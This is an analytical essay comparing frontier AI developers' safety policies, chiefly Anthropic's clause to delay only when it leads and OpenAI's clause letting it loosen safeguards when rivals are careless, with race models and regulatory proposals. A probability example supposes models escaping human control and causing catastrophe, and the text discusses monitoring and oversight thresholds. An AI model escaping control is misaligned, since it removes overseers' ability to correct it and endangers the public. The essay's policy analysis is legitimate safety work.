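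The reply is that many other people would see a bad argument. Anthropic must share the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously and don't have to send these complaints to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. If the company called a poor argument strong, some of these people might complain to the board, resign or talk to journalists.

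METR's review supports this reply. METR, an outside group, found that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, and it publicly called the evidence inadequate even though Anthropic could have blocked publication. But fewer employees now have full access. Until July, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. The new minimum is 200 employees, less than 4 percent of the roughly 5,300 that Anthropic has by thezvi's account. Anthropic says some of the material is too sensitive to share more widely.

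This scrutiny works best when a published report contains a weak argument. Anthropic could avoid making the argument by deciding that its lead was no longer significant, often without publishing its reasons. External review is also required only if Anthropic concludes that a model is highly capable, and the lead clause depends on the same conclusion. A company that wanted to avoid both could keep finding reasons to doubt that any particular model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, which is some evidence of good faith, though it didn't say which model was responsible.

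Williams and Freund also argue that the old promise to pause gave Anthropic more reason not to release a model without adequate safeguards, because doing so would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is unacceptable but justifies a release anyway. The lead clause is still a promise to delay, so an obvious breach could embarrass Anthropic. But the clause leaves so many terms undefined that outsiders could rarely prove a breach.

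Anthropic could fix some of this without new laws. Williams and Freund suggest that the company require board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability, which they think would increase accountability with relatively little burden. For the lead clause, Anthropic could require the board and the LTBT to approve any decision to end a delay, whether because of a strong argument or because the company has lost its lead, and publish its reasons each time. The board could still amend the policy, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could no longer end a delay on their own.

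## Does it make sense to delay only when ahead?

Even if Anthropic followed the lead clause to the letter, it could carry on with a model that it couldn't show to be safe as soon as a competitor caught up. The case for allowing this starts from the collective action problem that Anthropic gave as its main reason for the 2026 rewrite. Its premises are:

- The total risk from AI depends on what every frontier developer does, so one developer can't keep it low alone.
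- A developer that stops while level with its rivals or behind them barely slows the field, and it loses influence over how others build AI.
- A developer that is ahead can stop for a while without losing its place, and can spend that time on safety.

If all of this is true, a developer should delay when it leads and keep going when it doesn't.

### Does a rival's model make a pause pointless?

The total risk depends on every developer, but one developer's share of it can still be large. That share is small for misuse if rivals' models are just as useful to criminals. Similarly, if developer B protects its weights badly, thieves can take B's model, and developer A's excellent security makes little difference to what they can do.

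When the danger comes from models acting on their own, a developer can reduce risk by pausing even if it isn't ahead. Suppose developers A and B are equally advanced, and each has a model with an independent 5 percent chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe. With both models running, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 9.8 percent. If A stops, that chance falls to 5 percent, so A's pause removes almost half of the total risk even though B carries on.

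The chances probably aren't independent, because developers train their models in similar ways. If a shared flaw would make either both models fail or neither, the total would be 5 percent whether or not A paused. The chances are probably only partly correlated, so A's pause would lower the total, but by less than if they were independent.

A rival's carelessness is therefore a better excuse for relaxing safeguards against misuse and theft than for running a model that may have dangerous goals. But under the lead clause, Anthropic's duty to delay ends for all these risks once it loses its lead.

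### Stopping from behind

The strongest argument for treating leaders differently is that only the leader can postpone the first highly capable model, and by no more than the length of its lead. In a hypothetical field of three developers, A will cross the automated R&D threshold in week 0, B in week 12 and C in week 20. If B or C stops for 30 weeks, the first highly capable model still arrives in week 0. If A stops for 30 weeks, the first such model comes from B in week 12.

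A follower's pause can still help in another way, by extending the leader's lead. If B stopped, A's closest active rival would be C, and A's lead would grow from 12 weeks to 20. A careful leader could use the extra eight weeks for safety work, though a careless one probably wouldn't.

Anthropic also argues that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. A developer that stopped training would still have its existing models and could keep studying them. Its research would become less relevant as rivals' models changed, but this would matter more in a pause of several years than in one of several months.

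People also disagree about how much influence a company has from second place. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good safety practices. In a footnote to his second essay, he writes that this still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Anthropic seems to have taken a stricter view elsewhere. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin, who attributes to the company the remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

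In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues against Anthropic pausing alone now because he expects that, in the current political climate, this would make the company look deluded and over-alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He can imagine future circumstances in which a lone pause would be right, but he has very little confidence that he could define them well enough in advance to turn them into a commitment.

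Karnofsky also thinks the leader is the most credible party to propose a joint pause. Companies that don't expect to win have more reason to accept a pause backed by regulation, so a developer may do more to bring one about by leading than by dropping out. This is plausible, but it justifies staying ahead only if the leader does propose the pause.

Some critics reply that carefulness is not a fixed trait, because a careful developer that matches a careless one's speed stops being careful in the respect that matters here. Anthropic could answer that at equal speed it would still have better monitoring and publish more about its risks. The value of keeping Anthropic near the front then depends on how large those differences are.

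### How much time a lead buys

If rivals keep their speed, a full stop under the lead clause can last at most *L* − *S* weeks, where *L* is the developer's lead and *S* is the smallest lead it still considers significant. Whether that is enough depends on *M*, the number of weeks the developer needs to build its safeguards and make a strong argument. The clause delays development by at most the smaller of *M* and *L* − *S*, and not at all if *L* is no larger than *S*.

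With the invented values *M* = 30, *L* = 12 and *S* = 4, the delay lasts 8 weeks. The developer then resumes with 22 weeks of safety work left and without the strong argument. It would have needed a 34-week lead to finish the work. The table varies these numbers, and its values are also invented.

| Situation | *M* | *L* | *S* | Delay in weeks | Does the developer finish its safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
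| Starting example | 30 | 12 | 4 | 8 | No, it is 22 weeks short |
| Much longer lead | 30 | 40 | 4 | 30 | Yes |
| Most safety work done in advance | 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Rivals slow to half speed | 30 | 12 | 4 | 16 | No, it is 14 weeks short |
| A rival is level | 30 | 0 | 4 | 0 | No |

In the fourth case, the lead shrinks by only half a week each week, so it lasts twice as long. This could happen if rivals had been progressing partly by copying the leader's released models and the leader stopped releasing them. But the developer has the most control over *M*, because it can begin the safety work long before it reaches the threshold. The clause gives it some reason to do so, since a leader that already has a strong argument doesn't need to stop.

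Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't allow a longer delay if rivals keep their speed. At half speed, the developer in the starting example could continue for 16 weeks before its lead fell to 4 weeks. But it would make 8 weeks' worth of progress in that time, so its next model would still arrive only 8 weeks late.

The real value of *M* is probably much larger than any one company's lead, which is often only a few months. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

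Leads shrink when developers delay, as the formula assumes. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model.

An eight-week delay could still be worthwhile, since a developer could use it to repair a known flaw or finish a monitoring system. But the benefit may not be proportional to the time. Eight weeks might deliver about a quarter of the benefit if the 30-week programme consists of many independent improvements, but if the programme is one secure data centre, it would still be under construction and provide no benefit yet.

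### What happens if every developer adopts the clause?

Suppose developers A, B and C all adopt the lead clause, cross the threshold within two weeks of one another and each need 30 weeks to finish their safeguards. None has clear evidence that it leads, or a careful rival to match, so all three continue development. If they had all stopped for 30 weeks, they would have finished in the same order, with their safeguards in place.

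The clause therefore fails in the situation Anthropic used to justify it, where each company would accept a pause if the others paused too. Karnofsky sees the commitments about competitors as a way to signal intentions, not as a robust solution to the coordination problem, and rates their benefits and downsides as fairly low.

If every developer adopts the policy of delaying only when ahead, it works a little better when one of them has a lead. Suppose developer A leads by 12 weeks and stops for 8. Its closest rival is then only 4 weeks behind, so nobody has a duty to delay, and everyone continues without a strong argument.

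Developers who are level with each other could instead promise to stop if all the others at the threshold stop too, but a single holdout would release everyone from the promise. Tech Trenches described an earlier Anthropic pledge of this kind as one "that never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. Karnofsky's view that certain companies near the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity supports this criticism.

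The members of such an agreement could instead ignore holdouts that are far enough behind, and pause together for as long as the closest outsider remained more than *S* weeks away. The group would act like a single leader, and *L* would be its lead over the closest outsider. If all the leading US companies joined, that outsider would probably be Chinese, and *L* would be at least several months instead of a few weeks. A pause by the group could therefore last much longer than one by any single member.

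### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) uses game theory to analyse a similar problem. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

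A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams and ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins safely, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The role of a lead is clearest when every team knows every other team's capability. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. If it chose more safety than that, the second team would have reason to cut its own safety and overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and accepts a 40 percent chance of disaster. With twice the lead, it would choose complete safety. This supports the premise that a lead gives a developer room to be cautious.

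Extra teams usually make disaster more likely because they narrow the gap between the top two. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, the average gap is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. At maximum enmity, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent.

Information can also increase the danger in this model. Teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. With two teams and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if they know nothing and averages 67 percent if they know everything. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would change the outcome, whereas teams that know they are close both have a strong reason to cut it.

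Under the lead clause, Anthropic has to delay only if it has good information about its rivals. A system for comparing companies could provide that information and trigger a delay when one company was far ahead, but it could also intensify the race when two were close. Even if an evaluator told a company only whether all its rivals were far from the threshold, an answer of "no" would reveal that the race was close.

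The model is much simpler than the real industry, with one race, one winner, one choice of safety level, and no regulators or agreements. Real companies release many models, watch one another and can change course. The model also treats safety purely as a disadvantage, while real customers may prefer a company they trust. The assumption of a single winner fits better if automated research lets the first company across the threshold take a permanent lead. The percentages are a poor guide to the actual danger, but the direction of the results is informative. The model predicts only what self-interested teams would do, so it doesn't justify evenly matched teams in cutting safety.

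### A reason not to find a lead

Critics can object that the lead clause rewards a developer for denying that it is ahead. Karnofsky saw pressure in the old RSP to find that a model falls short of a threshold. The lead clause keeps some of that pressure and adds an incentive to conclude that a rival may be close. Even without dishonesty, Anthropic could avoid the duty to delay by not looking hard for evidence about its rivals, since the duty starts only when it has clear evidence.

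A developer might be tempted to deny that it leads so that it doesn't have to delay. One reply is that a denial would be embarrassing, because companies like to tell customers and investors that they lead. This is only a weak deterrent, since advertisements concern products on sale and the clause concerns automated research. A better reply is that the temptation is smaller than before, because the old promise could have delayed Anthropic by years, while the lead clause would usually delay it by a few months at most.

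Anthropic could remove much of the incentive by reversing the burden of proof, so that it had to delay unless it had good evidence that a rival was close. Karnofsky opposes rules that require a pause when evidence about competitors is missing, because they could commit the company to a large sacrifice that nobody thinks is a good idea. A time limit would partly address his objection. If the duty to delay expired after 12 weeks unless Anthropic confirmed its lead, a mistaken delay would last at most 12 weeks.

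### Racing in order to be able to pause

A developer must gain a lead before it can use one to delay, and the effort to gain it may speed up everyone. Amodei accepts this tension, writing that a leading company pulls others towards good practices more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

Delaying only when ahead may not make up for the acceleration that produced the lead. Suppose all developers would have crossed the threshold in week 100, but one invests heavily and crosses it in week 88, 12 weeks ahead of the others. Under the delay formula with *S* = 4, it delays for 8 weeks and resumes in week 96. Work beyond the threshold still begins 4 weeks earlier than if the company had never tried to lead. If rivals respond to its investment and arrive in week 94, its lead is only 6 weeks, so it delays for 2 and that work begins in week 90. When a lead comes entirely from the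 leader's own acceleration, the delay never offsets the last *S* weeks of that lead.

Anyone who defends delaying only when ahead has to argue that the leader's care and example are worth more than the lost weeks. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He claims that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He also rejects the idea that a Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

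Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is not persuaded. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and is drawing others into both races. He considers this a bad deal because he finds even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", and because a company can set an example from second or joint first place. He likes the recruiting effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about what matters to recruits.

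Amodei's evidence is an anecdote from an interested party, but it describes a specific mechanism that other companies could confirm or deny. The mechanism explains how a practice such as publishing risk reports might spread, though it is less clear that a costly pause could spread the same way. Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to want the lead and would probably pursue it without the clause. The clause is therefore not much to blame for the race, but it is also a poor justification for joining the race.

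### Risk that everyone imposes

Another objection is moral. If a 5 percent chance of catastrophe is too much for one company to impose on the public, it doesn't become acceptable when a second company imposes one too. The public hasn't agreed to either risk, and the second adds to the danger.

Anthropic would reply that if its pause left the total risk unchanged and gave influence to a less careful company, the people at risk would be no safer and might be worse off. This argument is serious for risks such as misuse, where one model can substitute for another, but much weaker where each model adds its own danger. It also relies on Anthropic's forecast of what rivals would do, and Anthropic earns money if that forecast favours going ahead.

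Karnofsky writes that a lone pause could be right on both consequentialist and non-consequentialist grounds, which means some acts may be wrong even if refusing to do them changes little. He also wouldn't want Anthropic to proceed with high-risk systems while an industry-wide pause or slowdown looked achievable. He adds that if Anthropic did proceed, its Risk Report would have to describe what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

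The objection is convincing as a claim about what is acceptable, but it doesn't settle what a company should do when every option is unacceptable. It is strongest as an argument against calling such a situation safe. A company that continued because its rivals had could at least say plainly that the risk was too high and ask governments to stop every company, including itself.

### A waiting period for everyone

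A rule that applies to all developers would make the lead condition unnecessary, because no developer would fall behind by obeying it. Amodei proposes several such rules for US law, including a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable frontier model, a company couldn't use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could extend the period substantially. Lifland (2026) quotes and assesses this proposal for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

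Making a company wait before it uses a new model to develop the next one is meant to interrupt recursive self-improvement. The wait gives staff some time to examine the model before it influences its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

AI Futures estimates that the proposed legal waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland calls the estimates highly uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The delays are presumably not longer partly because companies could continue their research with older models during each wait.

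A waiting period would produce a two-month delay, about as long as the one in the starting example, even if several companies were level. But companies wouldn't need a strong argument at the end, so a company could start using a dangerous model on day 91. Regulators would also have to separate capability research from safety research, which often use the same experiments. A company might avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater".

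### Blocking dangerous models or limiting capability

Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block dangerous models, including internal ones, under a well-defined administrative process. This is the closest replacement for Anthropic's old promise. The regulator would judge the absolute risk, and a company couldn't defend itself by pointing to its rivals.

Lifland supports the power but expects bitter arguments over its use because the science of risk assessment is immature. He still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. To slow the field, however, AI Futures favours a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. A regulator can measure computing power more easily than judge the strength of a safety argument. But a cap limits safe and dangerous research alike, and better algorithms let companies do more with the same computers.

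A few hours after Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Unlike a waiting period, which slows the growth of capabilities, these limits would cap them.

Once a company reached such a limit, it would gain nothing by racing further, and followers catching up wouldn't force it to resume. It could delay for the full *M* weeks, however small its lead. But the limit would have to be measurable, and developers already disagree about simpler comparisons between models. If it applied only to systems well beyond human ability, it could also come too late to address the dangers of automated research. Most importantly, someone has to decide when to raise a flexible limit. If the companies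 decide, they could keep competing by disputing the limit.

### What companies could do before a law passes

Laws take time, so Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, with embedded evaluators to check compliance, according to The Indian Express. He argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without any of them losing its commercial position. That is true only if nearly all close competitors take part.

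EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in a roadmap of 19 October that rules against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the speed of development. The company aims to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, and promised an explanation if it decides not to. It also aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

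The framework on pace could fill a gap in the lead clause, which depends on one model crossing one threshold. Research can also become dangerously fast through many small steps, and a limit on pace could apply earlier. Anthropic could choose a limit that doesn't depend on its position in the race, but it hasn't committed to doing so. In the RSP, Anthropic describes the goals in its roadmaps as public targets and "not hard commitments".

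### Is a domestic slowdown enough without China?

US laws and agreements between US companies would leave Chinese developers free to catch up. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would slow US AI development while restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protecting models from theft and acting against unauthorised distillation. His September plan also includes coordination with China, though he warns that some of the plan's steps may be much harder than others.

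Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland objects that precautions on that scale won't be enough. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, though Amodei doesn't say so explicitly. AI Futures believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

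The same formula shows what they disagree about. Amodei puts the gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12 months, Mathur reported. If the United States wanted to keep a three-month margin, a complete domestic stop could last three to nine months, short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. If chip controls and better security halved China's speed, the stop could last six to 18 months, which reaches the lower part of his range. But if the safety work took five years, China would have to slow to about 15 percent of its normal speed, even with a 12-month gap.

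The dispute therefore depends mostly on how long it takes to learn to build very capable AI safely. Amodei thinks a modest amount of extra time would help a lot, because researchers can learn so much from studying current models. AI Futures doesn't believe that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI. Neither side has a reliable estimate, since nobody has solved the problem. That uncertainty is a reason not to rely on a domestic slowdown alone, because if the work takes longer than expected, the United States would lose its lead before it was ready.

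AI Futures recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. This fallback has the same form as Anthropic's lead clause, with a country in place of a company. But AI Futures would first use the lead to seek an agreement, which Anthropic's clause doesn't require.

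## How do other developers' frameworks treat competitors?

In its two frameworks for managing severe risks, OpenAI doesn't promise to delay development when it leads the field. Its duties depend on what its models can do and how well its safeguards work, regardless of its position relative to competitors. However, it may lower its safeguards if a competitor is careless.

### When OpenAI must stop

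The main document is the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), which covers capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model at the High threshold makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard.

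This rule resembles the promise Anthropic withdrew in February 2026. It also covers dangers that Anthropic's lead clause leaves out, such as a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen.

For AI research, however, OpenAI's threshold for the pace of progress is much higher than Anthropic's. OpenAI requires a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Its example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies that the step would normally take about 20 weeks. Anthropic requires only a doubling of the pace, which would mean completing the same step in 10 weeks. At METR's estimate of about 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic is close to its own threshold and far from OpenAI's. OpenAI's threshold has a second test, a superhuman research-scientist agent, which a model might pass sooner.

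### The clause on careless rivals

OpenAI also plans for the possibility that another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area, on three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is making the change.
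- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim.

OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. The clause is somewhat narrower than the exception in Anthropic's policy from October 2024 to February 2026. Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards even if a rival was only about to cross a threshold, but OpenAI has to confirm that the rival has already crossed it.

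The last condition keeps OpenAI more protective than the careless rival, but possibly not by much. Suppose the rival's filter stops 20 percent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stops 99 percent. If OpenAI weakened its filter to stop only 50 percent, it would still be more protective than the rival, but 50 times as many dangerous requests would get through. The first condition has to prevent this, and whether it does depends on how many of the users making those requests could get the same help from the rival. If every developer had the same clause, they could all weaken their safeguards towards the level of the most careless developer, though not below it.

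OpenAI would find the first condition hardest to meet for models that might act dangerously on their own, because each such model adds danger regardless of what rivals are running. The clause doesn't distinguish this danger from misuse but, read carefully, it would rarely let OpenAI relax its safeguards against models acting on their own.

Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had kept its pause promise and then relied on its exception for careless rivals, it would have had an incentive to claim that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. OpenAI has the same incentive under its clause. Public acknowledgement helps because outsiders can then challenge the claim, but OpenAI makes the assessment itself.

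The clause made OpenAI's policy more permissive. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The wording supports this reading, provided the clause's conditions are met. It is less clear whether OpenAI could also use the clause to resume training. The clause covers the safeguards OpenAI requires in an area, and some of these apply during development at the Critical threshold, so lowering the requirements could plausibly end a halt early.

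### How rivals affect ordinary decisions

OpenAI also takes competitors into account in a less visible way. When its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' released models already pose and any public evidence of those companies' safeguards. OpenAI attaches none of the three conditions to this step, so the group could recommend a release partly because rivals had released similar models, without treating this as a formal change to its safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but may summarise or redact it.

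OpenAI decides whether its model crosses the High threshold in biology by comparing the help the model gives with the help available from tools in 2021, so a rival's model can't change the result. If OpenAI used today's tools as the baseline, each new model might seem to add little to the previous one, and the industry could become much more dangerous without any single model crossing the threshold.

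OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the members of the advisory group and can act without its advice. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. But OpenAI doesn't require the board to approve a reduction in safeguards beforehand, whereas Anthropic needs its board's approval to rely heavily on marginal risk.

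OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. The blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considered the new version clearly better than the old one but objected that OpenAI generally didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework wasn't much of a commitment. The same criticism applies to the clause that allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI must "rigorously" confirm what the rival has done, but it doesn't specify how sure it must be that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the risk.

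### The framework for regulators

OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has no exception for cases where rivals are careless. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless the company adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. OpenAI (2026) published the framework on 28 May to explain how it complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

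The Frontier Governance Framework may limit OpenAI's use of the rival clause in its Preparedness Framework, because SB 53 obliges the company to follow the former. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards because of a rival, it would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable under the Frontier Governance Framework. That document also uses a lower bar for serious harm, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

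The protection is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable. The evidence it may use includes market analyses and insights from other deployed models, so it could take rivals into account without a special clause. OpenAI can also amend the framework if it publishes material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days.

### Did OpenAI change the clause in 2026?

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company would revise its Preparedness Framework to combine its safeguards for training and deployment, but didn't mention the clause on careless rivals. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

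OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new version by the end of November, so the clause from April 2025 probably still applies. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. But in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, it designated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework and described the safeguards for that level.

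OpenAI's practice has changed faster than its framework. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used by aviation and nuclear companies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

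A safety case resembles the strong argument that Anthropic must make under its lead clause, but OpenAI's proposal applies to each training run, whether or not the company leads the field. The proposal could therefore slow OpenAI down even when a rival is equally advanced. OpenAI describes fully rigorous safety cases as an aspiration and is still writing the framework that would formalise the practice.

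OpenAI has also begun to argue for standards that would make the rival clause less necessary. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One reason OpenAI gave for common standards was that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

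OpenAI says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and it has asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. Taken literally, this means OpenAI would not build it that way even if a rival were about to build superintelligence. But OpenAI has not yet turned the statement into a rule. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours a combination of collective action by developers and government intervention, and promises concrete proposals on pacing later.

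### The Charter's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI reversed the logic of the rival clause by promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the final stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

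The Charter's promise, which applies when OpenAI is behind, could complement Anthropic's lead clause, which applies when Anthropic is ahead. Suppose both companies kept these promises, Anthropic led by six months, and OpenAI judged Anthropic to be careful and close to AGI. OpenAI would stop competing, so Anthropic could delay for longer without another company catching up. Anthropic would then have time for safety work, which the lead clause alone doesn't guarantee.

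However, OpenAI would stop competing only if it judged its rival to be value-aligned and safety-conscious. It gave no test for these qualities, and a company has strong commercial reasons to conclude that its competitor has neither. It also left the details to agreements with each project. Still, the promise to stop competing is more demanding than anything about careful rivals in OpenAI's current frameworks.

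### Google DeepMind, Meta and the Seoul pledge

In February 2025, a year before Anthropic rewrote the RSP, Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework presented some measures as recommendations for the whole field because they do little good unless other developers adopt them too. It also said that Google DeepMind's own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic followed much the same reasoning in 2026 when it separated its own plans from its industry-wide recommendations.

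Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, included a plan to stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable someone to cause a catastrophe and Meta couldn't reduce the risk enough. Even without a separate exception for competitors, a careless rival could affect this test. If the rival had already released a model that enabled the same attack, Meta's model would arguably not uniquely enable it, and the plan to stop might never apply. OpenAI avoids this problem in biology by using the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

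These frameworks followed a joint pledge that makes no exception for when competitors are careless. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to define the level at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The pledge was voluntary, and each company could set its own thresholds. A company could therefore avoid conflict with the pledge by defining its threshold as the risk its model added to the risk from other models.

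The pledge led companies to publish frameworks, and OpenAI (2025) said before the February 2025 Paris summit that it remained committed to its Seoul promises. The promise to stop has been less durable. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three company policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic has since made its main duty to delay conditional on leading the field.

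Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, especially on pausing deployment, because many modelled their frameworks on the RSP. They found that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in as structured a way as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. A company that copied only the weaker commitment would therefore leave outsiders with less protection and no additional information. They encourage other companies to copy Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguards.

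### What happens when a rival is careless?

The table compares the main commitments at OpenAI and Anthropic. It treats Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors separately from its lead clause.

| Commitment | What triggers it | Effect of rivals' conduct | Does it cover training? | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | OpenAI's own model crosses it | None, unless OpenAI uses the rival clause | Yes | Results and reasoning for major deployments |
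| OpenAI's rival clause | A rival builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Careless rivals can loosen OpenAI's duties | Possibly, at the Critical threshold | OpenAI must announce the change and support its claim to be safer |
| OpenAI's Charter | A careful rival comes close to AGI first | A careful rival requires OpenAI to stop competing | Yes, by implication | None specified |
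| Anthropic's lead clause | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and clear evidence that it leads | A rival that catches up ends the duty | Yes | No separate announcement |
| Anthropic's duty to match | All rivals at or near the threshold have strong safeguards | Careful rivals tighten the duty, and one careless rival removes it | Yes | No separate announcement |

Suppose a rival releases a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and users can easily bypass its safeguards. OpenAI has an equally capable model but hasn't finished its own safeguards. Its framework would normally require it to hold the model back. Because the rival's model is public, OpenAI could test it, confirm the problem and announce that it was lowering its requirements. It would still have to be safer than the rival and show that its release wouldn't meaningfully increase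 the overall risk. If the rival's model was expensive or available in only a few countries, a cheap worldwide release by OpenAI could easily fail that test. The clause that allows this doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards once the rival has fixed the problem.

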